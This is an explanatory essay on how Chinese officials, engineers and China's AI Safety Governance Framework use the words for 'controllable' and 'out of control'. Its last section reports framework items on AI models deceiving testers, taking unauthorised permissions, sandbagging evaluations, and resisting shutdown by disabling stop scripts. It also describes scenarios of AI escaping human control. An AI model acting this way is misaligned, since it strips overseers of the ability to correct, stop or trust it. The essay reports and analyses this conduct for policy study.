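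On 10 January 2020, Wang Guangfa, a Beijing respiratory specialist on the expert group for the outbreak, told an interviewer that the outbreak was on the whole 可防可控 (preventable and controllable). He based this on the patients' condition and the extent of the spread (China News Network, *Interview with Wang Guangfa*, 2020). Five days later, the Wuhan health commission no longer ruled out limited transmission between people but considered the risk of sustained transmission low (Yicai Global, *Covid-19 Outbreak*, 2020).

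*Still Preventable and Controllable*, a user-made timeline on Time.Graphics, attributes the phrase 仍可防可控 ("still preventable and controllable") to the National Health Commission on 19 January. The timeline is weak evidence for the exact wording. If the commission used that wording, it was admitting, by saying "still", that the situation might change.

The evidence available that day was mixed. The journal article *How does Wuhan respond to 2019-nCoV outbreak when the Spring Festival comes?* reports that Wuhan had released 681 of 763 close contacts from observation without finding an infection among them. But according to the Centre for Health Protection's *CHP provides latest information on pneumonia cases of novel coronavirus infection*, the National Health Commission also told Hong Kong that some patients had no exposure to the seafood market linked to the early cases, which means they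 must have caught the virus somewhere else.

Within a day, on 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, who led a national team of experts, confirmed that the virus passed between people and had infected medical staff. In Yicai Global's *China Confirms Human-to-Human Transmission of 2019-nCoV* (2020), he describes two patients in Guangdong, far to the south, who fell ill after relatives had visited Wuhan. Wang Xiaodong (2020) reported in *Expert* that Zhong still expected the outbreak to stay smaller than the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, which infected about 8,000 people worldwide.

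At a briefing on 22 January, Li Bin, a deputy head of the National Health Commission, acknowledged some community transmission and a risk of further spread. The commission had received reports of 440 cases and nine deaths, though Li attributed part of the rapid rise to better diagnosis and newly distributed test kits. The *Zhengzhou Evening News* (2020) reports that he called on officials to 把疫情控制在武汉, "keep the epidemic within Wuhan". The verb kongzhi here describes a goal that officials had not yet reached.

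The lockdown of Wuhan began at ten the next morning, according to China Daily's *Senior health expert addresses key concerns amid outbreak* (2020). This was 13 days after Wang's first remark. On 26 January the health minister, Ma Xiaowei, said that 30 provinces and regions had confirmed or suspected cases and that people seemed to be infectious before they had symptoms. By 31 January China had nearly 10,000 infections, already more than the SARS total, and over 210 deaths. That day Wuhan's most senior official admitted that the slow response had made the epidemic worse, according to Medical Xpress' *Chinese official says slow response made virus epidemic worse* (2020).

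Ma also said that knowledge of the virus was 十分有限, "very limited". According to the *Zhengzhou Daily* (2020), he told reporters that scientists had not found its source and did not yet understand how it spread and caused disease. The Tsinghua glossary's technical definition of control requires a clear and accurate assessment, so by that definition nobody had grounds to call the outbreak controllable on 10 January.

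Wang tested positive on 21 January, and critics online were quoting his words back at him. Two days later, he told China News Network by telephone from an isolation ward that he still considered the epidemic 可防可控 (preventable and controllable). He said the response had escalated and society would bear a heavier burden, but control was possible as long as the right measures were in place. He compared the epidemic to influenza, which everybody accepts as preventable and controllable although it kills many people each year.

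This defence makes the claim much weaker. Someone who heard Wang on 10 January could reasonably have concluded that ordinary precautions would be enough. By 23 January he was applying the same word to an outbreak that required the authorities to close a city of 11 million people. If 可控 covers both situations, it doesn't help a family decide whether to travel for the Lunar New Year.

Later events in China partly supported Wang's claim that the outbreak was controllable. In his October 2021 speech, which also discussed corporate defaults, Yi described the pandemic as "under good control" in the country, with only sporadic cases. But the virus had spread around the world by then, so the claim holds only if we restrict it to China and leave out what it took to control the virus there.

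### Assessment, reassurance and commitment

An official can use 可控 to report an assessment, to reassure the public or to commit the government to an outcome. One sentence often does all three. It fails as an assessment if it is inaccurate, as reassurance if the public stays worried, and as a commitment if the government doesn't achieve the outcome.

Zou's remark about spillover is mainly an assessment. He supported it with facts about Evergrande's debts that an analyst could check, and it would have been wrong if one large bank had turned out to hold most of those debts. Liu's remark is closer to pure reassurance, meant to keep buyers and lenders calm, which it can do whether or not it is true. Yi's answer contains a commitment, because listeners who hear "we can prevent the risk from spreading" know whom to blame if it spreads. The phrase 风险可控 on its own is a weaker commitment because it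 doesn't specify who controls the risk.

Reassurance also has different effects in the two fields. It can help make a bank safer, because depositors who believe the bank is safe leave their money in it. In an epidemic it can increase the danger, since people who believe the disease is under control may stop taking precautions. Wang told his interviewer that he had wanted to encourage personal hygiene and protection, but the word 可控 gave his listeners a reason to worry less.

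If an official promises control and fails to deliver it, the failure can start a separate crisis of public opinion. That possibility gives the official a stronger reason to act, but also to play down bad news. Criticism of Wang peaked when the media revealed his infection.

### How much does the word tell a listener?

Regulators call a risk controllable when something has gone wrong and people have started to ask about it. They have no reason to say this about the debts of a healthy bank. Reuters described Zou's answer as "rare official comments" on the Evergrande crisis. Zou meant to reassure people, but someone who had never heard of Evergrande should have been more worried about it after the briefing than before.

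A listener also learns little from the word 可控 about whether a danger is small or large, because officials have reasons to use it for both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they say it in 90 of every 100 mild crises and 80 of every 100 severe ones. A listener who first thought mild and severe crises equally likely should, after hearing the word, put the chance of a mild one at 90/170, or about 53%.

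The details an official gives alongside the word "controllable" are more informative than the word itself. Zou's figures on Evergrande's creditors are more informative than Liu's general confidence, because they would have been harder to give if one bank had held most of the debt. It also matters what the official calls controllable. Events can contradict a claim that "spillover to the financial industry" is controllable, but Wang applied the word to "the epidemic", with no limit on place, time or cost, and so could still defend the same phrase while in an isolation ward.

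Officials outside China make similar claims. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the effects of trouble in risky American mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed, but Bernanke had the same reasons as Yi to sound calm, and he may well have believed what he said.

Evergrande and Wuhan are also a biased sample. They are famous because so much went wrong, while a small bank whose risks regulators call controllable, and which they then quietly rescue, is soon forgotten. Huarong is closer to that kind of case, and few people outside finance remember it. Disaster can follow when officials call a risk 可控, but two notorious cases can't show how often those officials turn out to be wrong. To estimate that, someone would have to collect every such statement from a given period and check what happened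 after each one.

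## What do engineers and technology planners mean by the same words?

Chinese engineers can describe a breakdown without referring to control, as a 故障 (guzhang, "fault") or 失效 (shixiao, "failure", literally "lose effect"). Shikong usually describes what a fault leads to. A battery cell with an internal short circuit has a fault, and it becomes shikong once its temperature is climbing and nothing in the car can bring it down. This usage is more precise than a central banker's 风险可控 ("risks are controllable"), because an engineer can name the quantity that is out of control and often the value at which control was lost.

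### Thermal runaway in batteries

Clemens (2025) explains that thermal runaway (热失控, re shikong) in a lithium-ion battery is a fast, self-sustaining reaction that continues because the battery produces heat faster than it can shed it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging thermal abuse mechanisms, diagnostic parameters, and safety standards*, review the reactions that set in as the temperature rises. A thin film that protects the negative electrode breaks down early. The exposed electrode then reacts with the liquid electrolyte, giving off heat that melts the plastic sheet between the electrodes. This causes a short circuit, which heats the cell further. At higher temperatures the positive electrode also decomposes, and in many designs it releases oxygen that feeds a fire.

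China's rules on thermal runaway in electric vehicle batteries are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 July 2026. An English translation, Code of China's *GB 38031-2025 Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (2025), defines thermal runaway as an "uncontrollable temperature rise" caused by a heat-releasing chain reaction in the cell. The Chinese consultation draft has the same definition, with 不可控 (bu kekong) for "uncontrollable". Defining shikong with kekong gives a test engineer nothing to measure, so an annex to the draft gives numbers.

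The tester picks a cell near the middle of the pack and either drives a steel needle into it at no more than a millimetre a second or heats it, from outside or with a film sealed inside. The cell counts as shikong if its temperature rises by at least 1 °C per second for more than three seconds and either its voltage has fallen by more than a quarter or it has reached the maker's maximum working temperature. The standard has a milder term, 热事件 (re shijian, "thermal event"), for a pack that is only well above its working temperature.

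After the tester triggers runaway in one cell, the pack must not catch fire or explode, an alarm must follow within five minutes, and smoke must not endanger the people in the car. In the draft, testers watch the pack for at least two hours and stop only when every sensor reads 60 °C or less. The previous rules only required manufacturers to fit a system that gave the occupants at least five minutes' warning, according to electrive's *China to introduce stricter EV battery standards in 2026* (2025). The Chinese government's website, gov.cn (2025), also lists a new test for blows to the underside of the battery and another for short circuits after 300 fast charges.

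Engineers running the test assume that one cell is lost. A cell can't be restored after runaway, so their task is to stop 热扩散 (re kuosan, "heat spread"), in which the cell triggers runaway in neighbouring cells. Here shikong is irreversible but limited in extent, so permanence alone does not give the word its catastrophic sense. Zou Lan reasoned similarly that Evergrande could fail as long as the losses did not spread beyond it.

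### Was Tiangong-1 out of control?

Tiangong-1 (天宫一号, "Heavenly Palace 1"), China's first space laboratory, went into orbit in September 2011 and fell into the South Pacific on 2 April 2018. During the laboratory's last two years in orbit, Chinese spokesmen and foreign journalists disagreed about whether it was out of control.

Pardini and Anselmo (2019), who monitored the station from Italy as it fell, write that a controlled re-entry was planned until a fatal failure on board in March 2016 made an uncontrolled one unavoidable. Their title calls this failure "the Loss of Control". In a note to the United Nations of May 2017, China's mission in Vienna wrote that the station's functions had failed (功能失效, gongneng shixiao) on 16 March 2016 and, in the same sentence, that the station had fully completed its historic mission. The mission reported that the station was intact, about 349 km up and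 sinking by some 160 metres a day. The note does not contain the word 失控 (shikong).

Foreign reporters were blunter. The Los Angeles Times' *The Chinese space lab is about to crash and burn* described rumours that China had lost control of the lab and British headlines about "out of control" equipment, though it noted that falling space junk had not injured anyone on land so far. Drake's *Chinese Space Station Crashes Back to Earth* (2018) states in a picture caption that "China lost control" of the station in 2016.

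In January 2018 Zhu Zongpeng, the chief designer of China's space laboratories, denied that Tiangong-1 was "out of control" and promised that Chinese scientists would "make it fall back to the Earth", according to China Daily's *Tiangong I space lab in 'stable' orbit* (2018). In China Daily's report of the day before, he said the wreckage would land in a designated area of the sea. The Chinese-language *Global Times* that month quoted an unnamed space expert who dismissed 失控 as a rumour in the Western media. He said the station would brake several times in space and then come down 受控 (shoukong, "under control").

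The station needed engines to brake, but Holger Krag, head of the European Space Agency's space debris office, told the journalist Leonard David (2018) that it no longer had usable propulsion. Krag thought the confusion arose because China still controlled the station's attitude (the direction it pointed) but not its orbit. Turning a spacecraft hardly changes its path, so nobody on the ground could choose where the station would land.

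The *Global Times* had also tried to check the matter. It concluded that the station had been in a controlled descent throughout, because official bulletins reported a stable attitude and an average altitude of 289.1 km one week and 286.5 km the next. But an uncontrolled fall would have produced the same figures, since thin air at that height drags down any satellite that doesn't fire its engines.

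Translation added to the confusion. In a second note to the United Nations, in December 2017, China said the station's flight attitude was stable (飞行姿态稳定, feixing zitai wending, literally "flight attitude stable"). The United Nations' English version has "stabilized attitude control". The Chinese describes theקraft's condition, while the English implies that somebody was maintaining it. Krag's account suggests that somebody was, but a reader who noticed only the word "control" could easily have thought it covered the orbit too.

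Three days before Tiangong-1 re-entered the atmosphere, the foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang spoke of China's "highly responsible attitude" and its repeated notices to the United Nations, in CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Tiangong-1* (2018). The space programme's announcement on 2 April, as a Chinese evening newspaper printed it the next day, gives the time of re-entry as about 8:15, based on 监测分析 (jiance fenxi, "monitoring and analysis"). It doesn't mention braking or call the fall 受控 (shoukong, "controlled"). The unnamed expert had named the right ocean, but the station's orbit passed mostly over sea.

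The foreign reports were right about the orbit. The Chinese denials were right that the danger was small but wrong that the descent was controlled. The Chinese review *Engineering methods for reentry prediction of uncontrolled spacecraft and space debris* uses a more neutral word that engineers already had, 无控 (wukong, "without control"), which describes a spacecraft's condition without suggesting that anyone lost control of it. The English "uncontrolled" can be equally neutral, and *Gas-kinetic unified algorithm for computable modeling of Boltzmann equation* applies it to Tiangong-1 in its full title. 失控 suggests that somebody had control and lost it, which a national space programme has obvious reasons to reject. Both sides were using the ordinary sense but disagreed about whether it applied.

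### Controllability in control theory

Control engineers treat 可控性 (kekongxing, "controllability") as a property that a system either has or lacks. Chinese textbooks also write it 能控性 (nengkongxing). Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, introduced the concept around 1960. The basic version concerns systems of the form

x' = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers that describe the state of the system, such as a satellite's position and speed, and x' is the rate at which they change. The matrix A describes how the system behaves without inputs. The inputs u are whatever someone can set, such as the thrust of an engine, and the matrix B describes how they affect the state. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some choice of inputs takes it from one to the other in a finite time.

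To test this, an engineer places the matrices B, AB and so on up to A^(n−1)B side by side. The system is controllable if the combined matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns point in n independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the system immediately. The system's own motion then turns a push in those directions into a push along the columns of AB, and then of A²B. The list stops at A^(n−1)B because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, higher powers of A add no new directions.

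Suppose n is 2 and A is diag(1, 2), so the system has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which grow by themselves at rates 1 and 2. There is one input. In the last row of the table, A is different, for comparison.

| A | B | AB | Rank of [B, AB] | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| diag(1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 | Yes |
| diag(1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | No |

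With B = (1, 0), the equations are x₁' = x₁ + u and x₂' = 2x₂. The input u does not appear in the second equation, so x₂ keeps growing regardless of u.

With B = (1, 1), the same input pushes on both quantities. It can still steer them separately because they grow at different rates, so an early push and a late push affect them in different proportions. If both start at 1, an input of about −4.12 for the first half of a time unit and +2.61 for the second half brings both to zero at the end of that unit. This doesn't work if the two growth rates are equal, as in the last row, because no input can then change how the gap between x₁ and x₂ grows.

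If nobody adjusted the input, both quantities in the system that passes the test would grow without limit, but the system is still kekong, like the fire that is still burning. A system that fails the test isn't always dangerous. If the growth rate of x₂ in the first row were −2 instead of 2, the input still couldn't control x₂, but x₂ would shrink toward zero on its own. The test also assumes the input can be as large as necessary, while real engines and regulators have limits.

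According to Krag, Tiangong-1 in its last months resembled the first row. The remaining inputs could turn the station but had almost no effect on its orbit.

The test doesn't specify who or what supplies the input u. It could come from a pilot's hand, a computer program or a hijacker's radio signal, and a stolen car is as controllable after the theft as before. An engineer who has proved that a system is controllable still has to find out who is controlling it, which matters as much for the robots and software agents in the AI Safety Governance Framework as for cars.

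### Cybernetics and Qian Xuesen

控制论 (kongzhilun, "theory of control") is the Chinese name for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the field with his book *Cybernetics* in 1948. Its main idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. Wiener took the English name from the Greek for "steersman", while the Chinese name contains the ordinary word for control, kongzhi.

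Qian Xuesen (钱学森, 1911–2009) did the most to establish the subject in China. He had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but the American authorities suspected him of communist ties and kept him from leaving the country for five years. During that time he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), which turned Wiener's ideas into methods for designers, including ways to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. He returned to China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme.

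In the late 1970s Qian began to apply these methods to government. In a 1978 article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, he, Xu Guozhi and Wang Shouyun presented systems engineering (系统工程, xitong gongcheng) as a technique for organising and managing. Missile projects had "overall design departments" that coordinated thousands of parts and people, and Qian wanted the state to have something similar. But in 1990 he, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei classed society among the "open complex giant systems" (开放的复杂巨系统), which they thought equations alone could not handle, and proposed combining computers and data with expert judgement.

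The best-known example of control engineering reaching into Chinese government is the one-child policy. Song Jian, a missile scientist who worked with Qian on the revised edition of *Engineering Cybernetics*, treated the birth rate as a control input and calculated how China's population would respond. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that his projections did much to persuade leaders to adopt a limit of one child for nearly all couples. But officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979, and Song's projections reached a wide public only in early 1980, which weakens a strong version of her claim. His projections may instead have led politicians to tighten a policy they had already begun.

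The evidence for later decades is mostly vocabulary and institutions. In 2013 Xi Jinping called reform "a complex piece of systems engineering" (复杂的系统工程) that no single department could manage, and used this to justify a new leading group at the top of the Party. The phrase carries Qian's idea of an overall design department, but Xi was not calculating a control input. Chinese officials call many tasks systems engineering, from poverty relief to education, and often mean only that the task has many connected parts. *Programming China* (2017), by the security researcher Samantha Hoffman, makes a stronger case, arguing that the Party's methods of managing society draw on the theory of complex systems.

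Qian influenced Chinese planners, and his school gave them a vocabulary for coordination and feedback. But an official who writes 控制疫情 ("contain the outbreak") need not be thinking of Wiener, because the ordinary dictionary senses of kongzhi are enough to explain the phrase.

### Independent, secure and controllable technology

Technology planners use kekong when they are concerned with who controls a technology. 自主可控 (zizhu kekong, "independent and controllable") describes technology that China can make or run without depending on foreigners. Its opposite is 受制于人 (shouzhi yu ren, "under others' control").

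The worry behind the phrase predates the current disputes over chips. Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), an annotated translation from a Party handbook, quotes a 2006 State Council plan as saying that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in areas vital to the economy and national security. Planners then still expected Chinese firms to master such technologies by joining world markets. By 2016 they were less confident. In an outline that year, the State Council warned that others controlled certain key core technologies, and it listed high-end general-purpose chips and equipment for making integrated circuits among the fields in which China needed national research and industrial capacity by 2020. In April 2016 Xi told a meeting on internet policy that dependence on others for core technology was the country's greatest hidden danger.

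安全可控 (anquan kekong, "secure and controllable") entered procurement rules during the same period. In September 2014 the banking regulator and three ministries told banks to increase their use of "secure and controllable" information technology by at least 15 percentage points a year, with a target of about 75% in 2019. The National Security Law of July 2015 extended the aim to core network technology, critical infrastructure, and information systems and data in important fields.

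When the Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, the CAC explained that the term meant a supplier must not exploit its product to take users' data illegally, control their equipment, or trap them into depending on it. The regulator treated 自主可控, 安全可控 and a third phrase, 安全可信 (anquan kexin, "secure and trustworthy"), as alike in this respect, and insisted that the rules were the same for Chinese and foreign firms. New measures for security reviews, also from 2017, required reviewers to examine a product's 可控性. Control theorists use the same word without specifying who holds the input, but these reviewers mainly had to consider whether the supplier could hold it against the user's will.

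The two older phrases still differ in emphasis. If a Chinese laboratory has inspected a foreign processor's design and found no security problems, a bank might accept the processor as secure and controllable. It still isn't independent, because its maker's government could forbid further sales. A Chinese processor with an undiscovered flaw would be independent but not secure. Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist who has campaigned for decades for home-grown chips and operating systems, argues that independence is necessary for security but does not guarantee it.

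Foreign companies complained that "secure and controllable" meant "Chinese". In January 2015 a group of American business associations wrote to the Party's cybersecurity leading group, which Xi headed, and asked it to postpone the banking rules. Guidance for the banks would have required suppliers to hand over source code, and the associations saw the policy as a barrier to trade. The regulator suspended the rules that April. In 2018 the United States Trade Representative repeated the complaint in its report on China's technology policies, saying that vague requirements let officials favour domestic suppliers without stating a preference.

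Procurement lists lend the complaint some support, even if the regulator's definition is neutral about nationality. Reuters reported in February 2015 that the American network company Cisco had 60 products on the central government's purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of approved processors for government computers under the related label 安全可靠 (anquan kekao, "secure and reliable"). The list included only processors from Chinese companies, leaving out Intel and AMD.

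The Chinese security case is also strong. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, leaked documents that showed the agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planting surveillance tools in it. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which soon halted its main operations. It imposed restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and broader controls on advanced chips in 2022. A country that buys all its processors abroad has reason to call them uncontrollable even if they all work perfectly. American officials used similar reasoning when they kept Huawei's equipment out of American networks.

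The same purchase can improve security and protect domestic firms, so the two aims are hard to separate. Economists cited by the Center for Strategic Translation say government funding for technological self-sufficiency is concentrated in industries where Chinese firms already have an advantage or could soon gain one. If security were the only aim, the government would presumably spend most where dependence on foreigners was worst. But officials may simply be avoiding projects that are likely to fail.

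Planners have since extended the phrase from products to supply chains. The Party's annual economic conference in December 2020 made strengthening the 自主可控 capacity of industrial and supply chains (产业链供应链) a priority. A chain can fail this standard because a foreign company makes one special chemical, even if nothing has malfunctioned and deliveries arrive on time. An English reader who sees "secure and controllable" in a plan for computer chips may think it describes how the chips will behave, but the planner means that nobody abroad can cut off the supply.

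### Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*

Shikong can also be a compliment. *Out of Control: The New Biology of Machines, Social Systems, and the Economic World* (1994), by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the American magazine *Wired*, appeared in Chinese in 2010 as 《失控》 (*Shikong*). The Chinese edition replaced the English subtitle with 全人类的最终命运和结局 ("the final fate and outcome of all humanity"), so buyers could easily have mistaken it for a book about catastrophe.

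Kelly writes about self-organisation. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and dance to advertise them. The livelier a scout's dance, the more bees visit its site, and eventually the whole swarm flies to one site. The queen doesn't choose it, and no bee has compared all the sites. Kelly finds the same pattern in ecosystems, markets and computer networks, and advises engineers to build machines that are also controlled from the bottom up.

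The book had enthusiastic readers in the Chinese internet industry. Zhang Xiaolong, who led the creation of the messaging service WeChat, recommended it to product designers. For them, 失控 could describe a service that grew in ways its makers had not planned, which they considered good as long as it kept attracting users.

Kelly lists the drawbacks of swarm systems alongside their benefits. Swarms waste effort and are hard to predict, understand and control. A person can guide one only as a shepherd guides a flock, by pressing at the right places. Kelly accepts these drawbacks because a swarm can adapt to conditions its designer never foresaw and survive the loss of many of its members.

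## Which senses appear in China's AI safety framework and rules?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework uses shikong and related phrases for cases ranging from a faulty warehouse robot to AI that escapes human control. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first two editions under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 and September 2025. It released the third on 14 September 2026, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

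None of the three editions is a law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first edition as a governance "toolbox". Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that 3.0 isn't compulsory but gives regulators a standard to measure companies against. The drafters therefore did not need terms that would hold up in court. Li Qiang looked for a Chinese definition of shikong for AI in late 2025, after two editions had been published, and found none, so readers have to work out the sense from each passage.

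### Five questions

Most passages become clear once a reader has answered these questions:

1. What is out of control, or supposed to be controllable? It could be a robot, a software agent, a body of knowledge or AI as a whole.
2. Who should control it? Chinese sentences often leave this out, so the answer may have to come from the surrounding text.
3. What harm do the drafters name? An accident in a factory suggests the ordinary sense, and a threat to human survival the catastrophic one.
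4. What remedy follows? If the remedy is to step in, stop the system and restart it, the drafters expect people to regain control.
5. Did the drafters inherit the phrase? Officials may repeat a formula because it is expected, so a phrase that they changed between editions is better evidence of what they had in mind.

Writers can still mean a phrase they inherited, just as a doctor who writes "take with food" on every prescription means it even though she no longer thinks about the words.

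### Framework 1.0

TC260's own English translation of the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), uses "loss of control" in an item about AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and transport. The Chinese is 性能下降、中断、失控 (xingneng xiajiang, zhongduan, shikong, "performance decline, interruption, shikong"). The causes are improper use and external attacks, and the harms are to people's safety, their property and the stability of the economy. Shikong has its ordinary sense here. A trading program, for example, might slow down, crash or place orders that nobody intended, and the last of these would be shikong.

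The escape scenario, in which AI gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans, appears separately, at the end of the list of ethical risks. Its Chinese heading is 未来脱离控制的风险 (weilai tuoli kongzhi de fengxian, "the risk of breaking away from control in future"). The 2024 framework therefore describes the faulty system as shikong and uses a different phrase for the escape.

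The remedies do not fit the scenario well. For ethical risks, TC260 (2024) recommends that developers filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and public health have emergency management and control measures. Neither would do much about an AI that had already copied itself onto computers in other countries. Another proposal, to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, fits better because the authorities would at least know which systems were powerful enough to worry about.

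### Survival and weapons in 2.0

The second edition attached the word shikong to the catastrophic sense. TC260 added a fifth principle, 可信应用、防范失控 (kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong, "trustworthy application, guarding against shikong"). As Tsinghua CISS quotes it, the principle called on everyone to guard strictly against shikong risks that threaten human survival and development, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Shikong here means that humanity loses control of AI. The remedies were technical protection, joint governance and "value alignment", which means getting AI systems to act on human values.

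TC260 also changed the heading of the escape scenario from 脱离控制 ("escape from control") to 脱离人类控制 ("escape from human control"), which specifies whose control the AI escapes. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second edition moved the scenario to a new category of "derivative" risks, which arise from the effects of widespread AI use on society. The category also includes unemployment and heavy electricity use. TC260 sorts risks into categories by where they come from, so it doesn't necessarily consider risks in the same category equally serious. It grades seriousness on a separate scale, from low to "extremely serious", based on the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used.

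Experts close to the regulator read the new principle in the catastrophic sense. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang 2025), a China Daily report, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls the second edition a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He wrote in a commentary for the CAC's website that the framework's aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and he listed humanity's long-term survival among the things it protects. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also describes an expert interpretation on the CAC site that mentions a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose".

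These commentaries show that the CAC was willing to publish the catastrophic reading under its own name, but they are weaker evidence of how the drafters ranked the danger. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, whom Jiang also quotes, mostly repeats the wording of the principle, so his reading adds little. Wang's commentary is more informative because he explains what he thinks has changed since version 1.0.

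Shikong has a different subject in the second edition's heading on weapons, 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 ("shikong of knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons"). The heading refers to the proliferation problem in Li's glossary entry, in which people misuse an AI that may be working properly.

TC260 covered the same danger in 1.0 under a plainer heading, "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Within a year, the drafters had replaced "misuse" with shikong. The subtitle of Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) lists abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI separately. The Chinese heading uses shikong for both kinds of problem.

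The passage fits neither sense neatly. The harm could be catastrophic, but no AI escapes, and the failure is a lapse of supervision like the one that lets a parolee disappear. Asking what is out of control is more useful here than choosing between the two senses.

The remedies in 2.0 also mix senses of shikong. One measure calls for consensus on handling the shikong risks of AI. It calls for controls on who uses AI for weapons-related purposes, which addresses misuse. It also calls for developers to test regularly whether a model might bring 技术失控风险 (jishu shikong fengxian, "risks of technical shikong"). The word "technical" would be unnecessary if shikong always meant that the machine itself had escaped human control.

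### Five phrases in 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses these terms in more ways than either earlier edition. The table applies the five questions to five phrases from the framework.

| Phrase | What is out of control or controllable | Who should control it | Harm named | Remedy | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 单体失控 (danti shikong, "single unit out of control") | One robot or vehicle in a group | Not named; presumably the operator | Disorder, paralysis, chains of accidents | Safeguards for AI applications | Common engineering language |
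| 智能体行为失控 (zhinengti xingwei shikong, "agent behaviour out of control") | Software agents | Humans | None in the principle itself | Laws, monitoring, warnings, emergency response | An older phrase, new to principle 1.5 |
| 风险可控 (fengxian kekong, "risk controllable") | The risks of trying out new technology | Regulators, by implication | None | Regulatory sandboxes | Yes, from finance and general policy |
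| 安全可控 (anquan kekong, "safe and controllable") | AI development in general | Not named | None | Greater awareness of risk | Yes, from technology policy |
| 脱离人类控制 (tuoli renlei kongzhi, "break away from human control") | AI | Humans | None where the phrase introduces the risks | Keeping AI under human control | Yes, from 2.0 |

The clearest ordinary use of shikong is 单体失控 (a single unit going out of control), which appears in an item on groups of machines, such as warehouse robots, unmanned swarms, production lines and cars that communicate with the road. If one robot veers off its route, others may swerve or stop, and the whole warehouse may come to a halt. TC260 also lists flaws in the machines' coordination rules and malicious machines that join the group. It worries that the risk from one unit will become systemic.

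Battery engineers also call a cell a 单体, and they have the same worry about heat. The item on robots does not suggest that the first machine wants anything or resists its operators.

Principle 1.1 recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, as mechanisms that keep risk controllable (风险可控) and leave room for error and correction. It applies the phrase to trials that have yet to start, whereas a central banker uses it about a company already in trouble. Controllable risk is a condition for permission here, so an AI service whose mistakes the company could not undo would be a poor candidate for a sandbox.

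Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write version 3.0 of the framework, repeats the point about room for error in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The same report describes the aim of testing and tracing AI as making risks 看得见、管得住 (kandejian, guandezhu, "visible and possible to keep in check"). Xi earlier used 管得住 about the internet.

In 3.0, 沙箱 (shaxiang), the Chinese word for sandbox, refers both to a regulatory sandbox, where regulators want companies to make some mistakes, and to the sealed computer environment in which engineers test a model. A passage about AI "breaking out of the sandbox" concerns the test environment, which nothing is supposed to leave.

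安全可控 is the least informative of the five. The preface uses it in part of a guiding principle, to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable, and the official notice repeats it word for word. The preface doesn't specify who would do the controlling. The phrase was also used earlier in procurement, where it concerned foreign suppliers. TC260 includes that concern among the risks inherent in AI, writing that certain countries use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools.

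The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, published by OhmyNews, calls this the most notable clause in 3.0, though 1.0 had a very similar item. Because of this clause, an official who uses 安全可控 in this setting could mean that AI behaves as intended, that no foreign government can cut off the supply of chips for it, or both.

The last phrase, 脱离人类控制, appears in the introduction to the chapter on risks. TC260 writes that AI affects society, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control, where 甚至 (shenzhi, "even") marks escape as the extreme case. The phrase has the catastrophic sense because the controller is humanity and what escapes is AI in general, though the sentence does not describe the damage.

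### What TC260 means by agent behaviour

智能体行为失控 is harder to place than the other four. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a flight or editing files. Wen explains in 杭州网 that AI moved from answering questions to performing tasks around the end of 2025, and that what agents do online now has effects in the physical world. TC260 accordingly gives agents their own risk category. Several items in it are ordinary security problems, such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions and corrupted memory.

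More serious behaviour appears under the risks of models, in an item headed 行为偏离预期 (xingwei pianli yuqi, "behaviour departs from expectations"). To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 adds a box of cases that it credits to industry reports:

- Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them.
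- Some recognised that they were being tested, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done to get a better evaluation.
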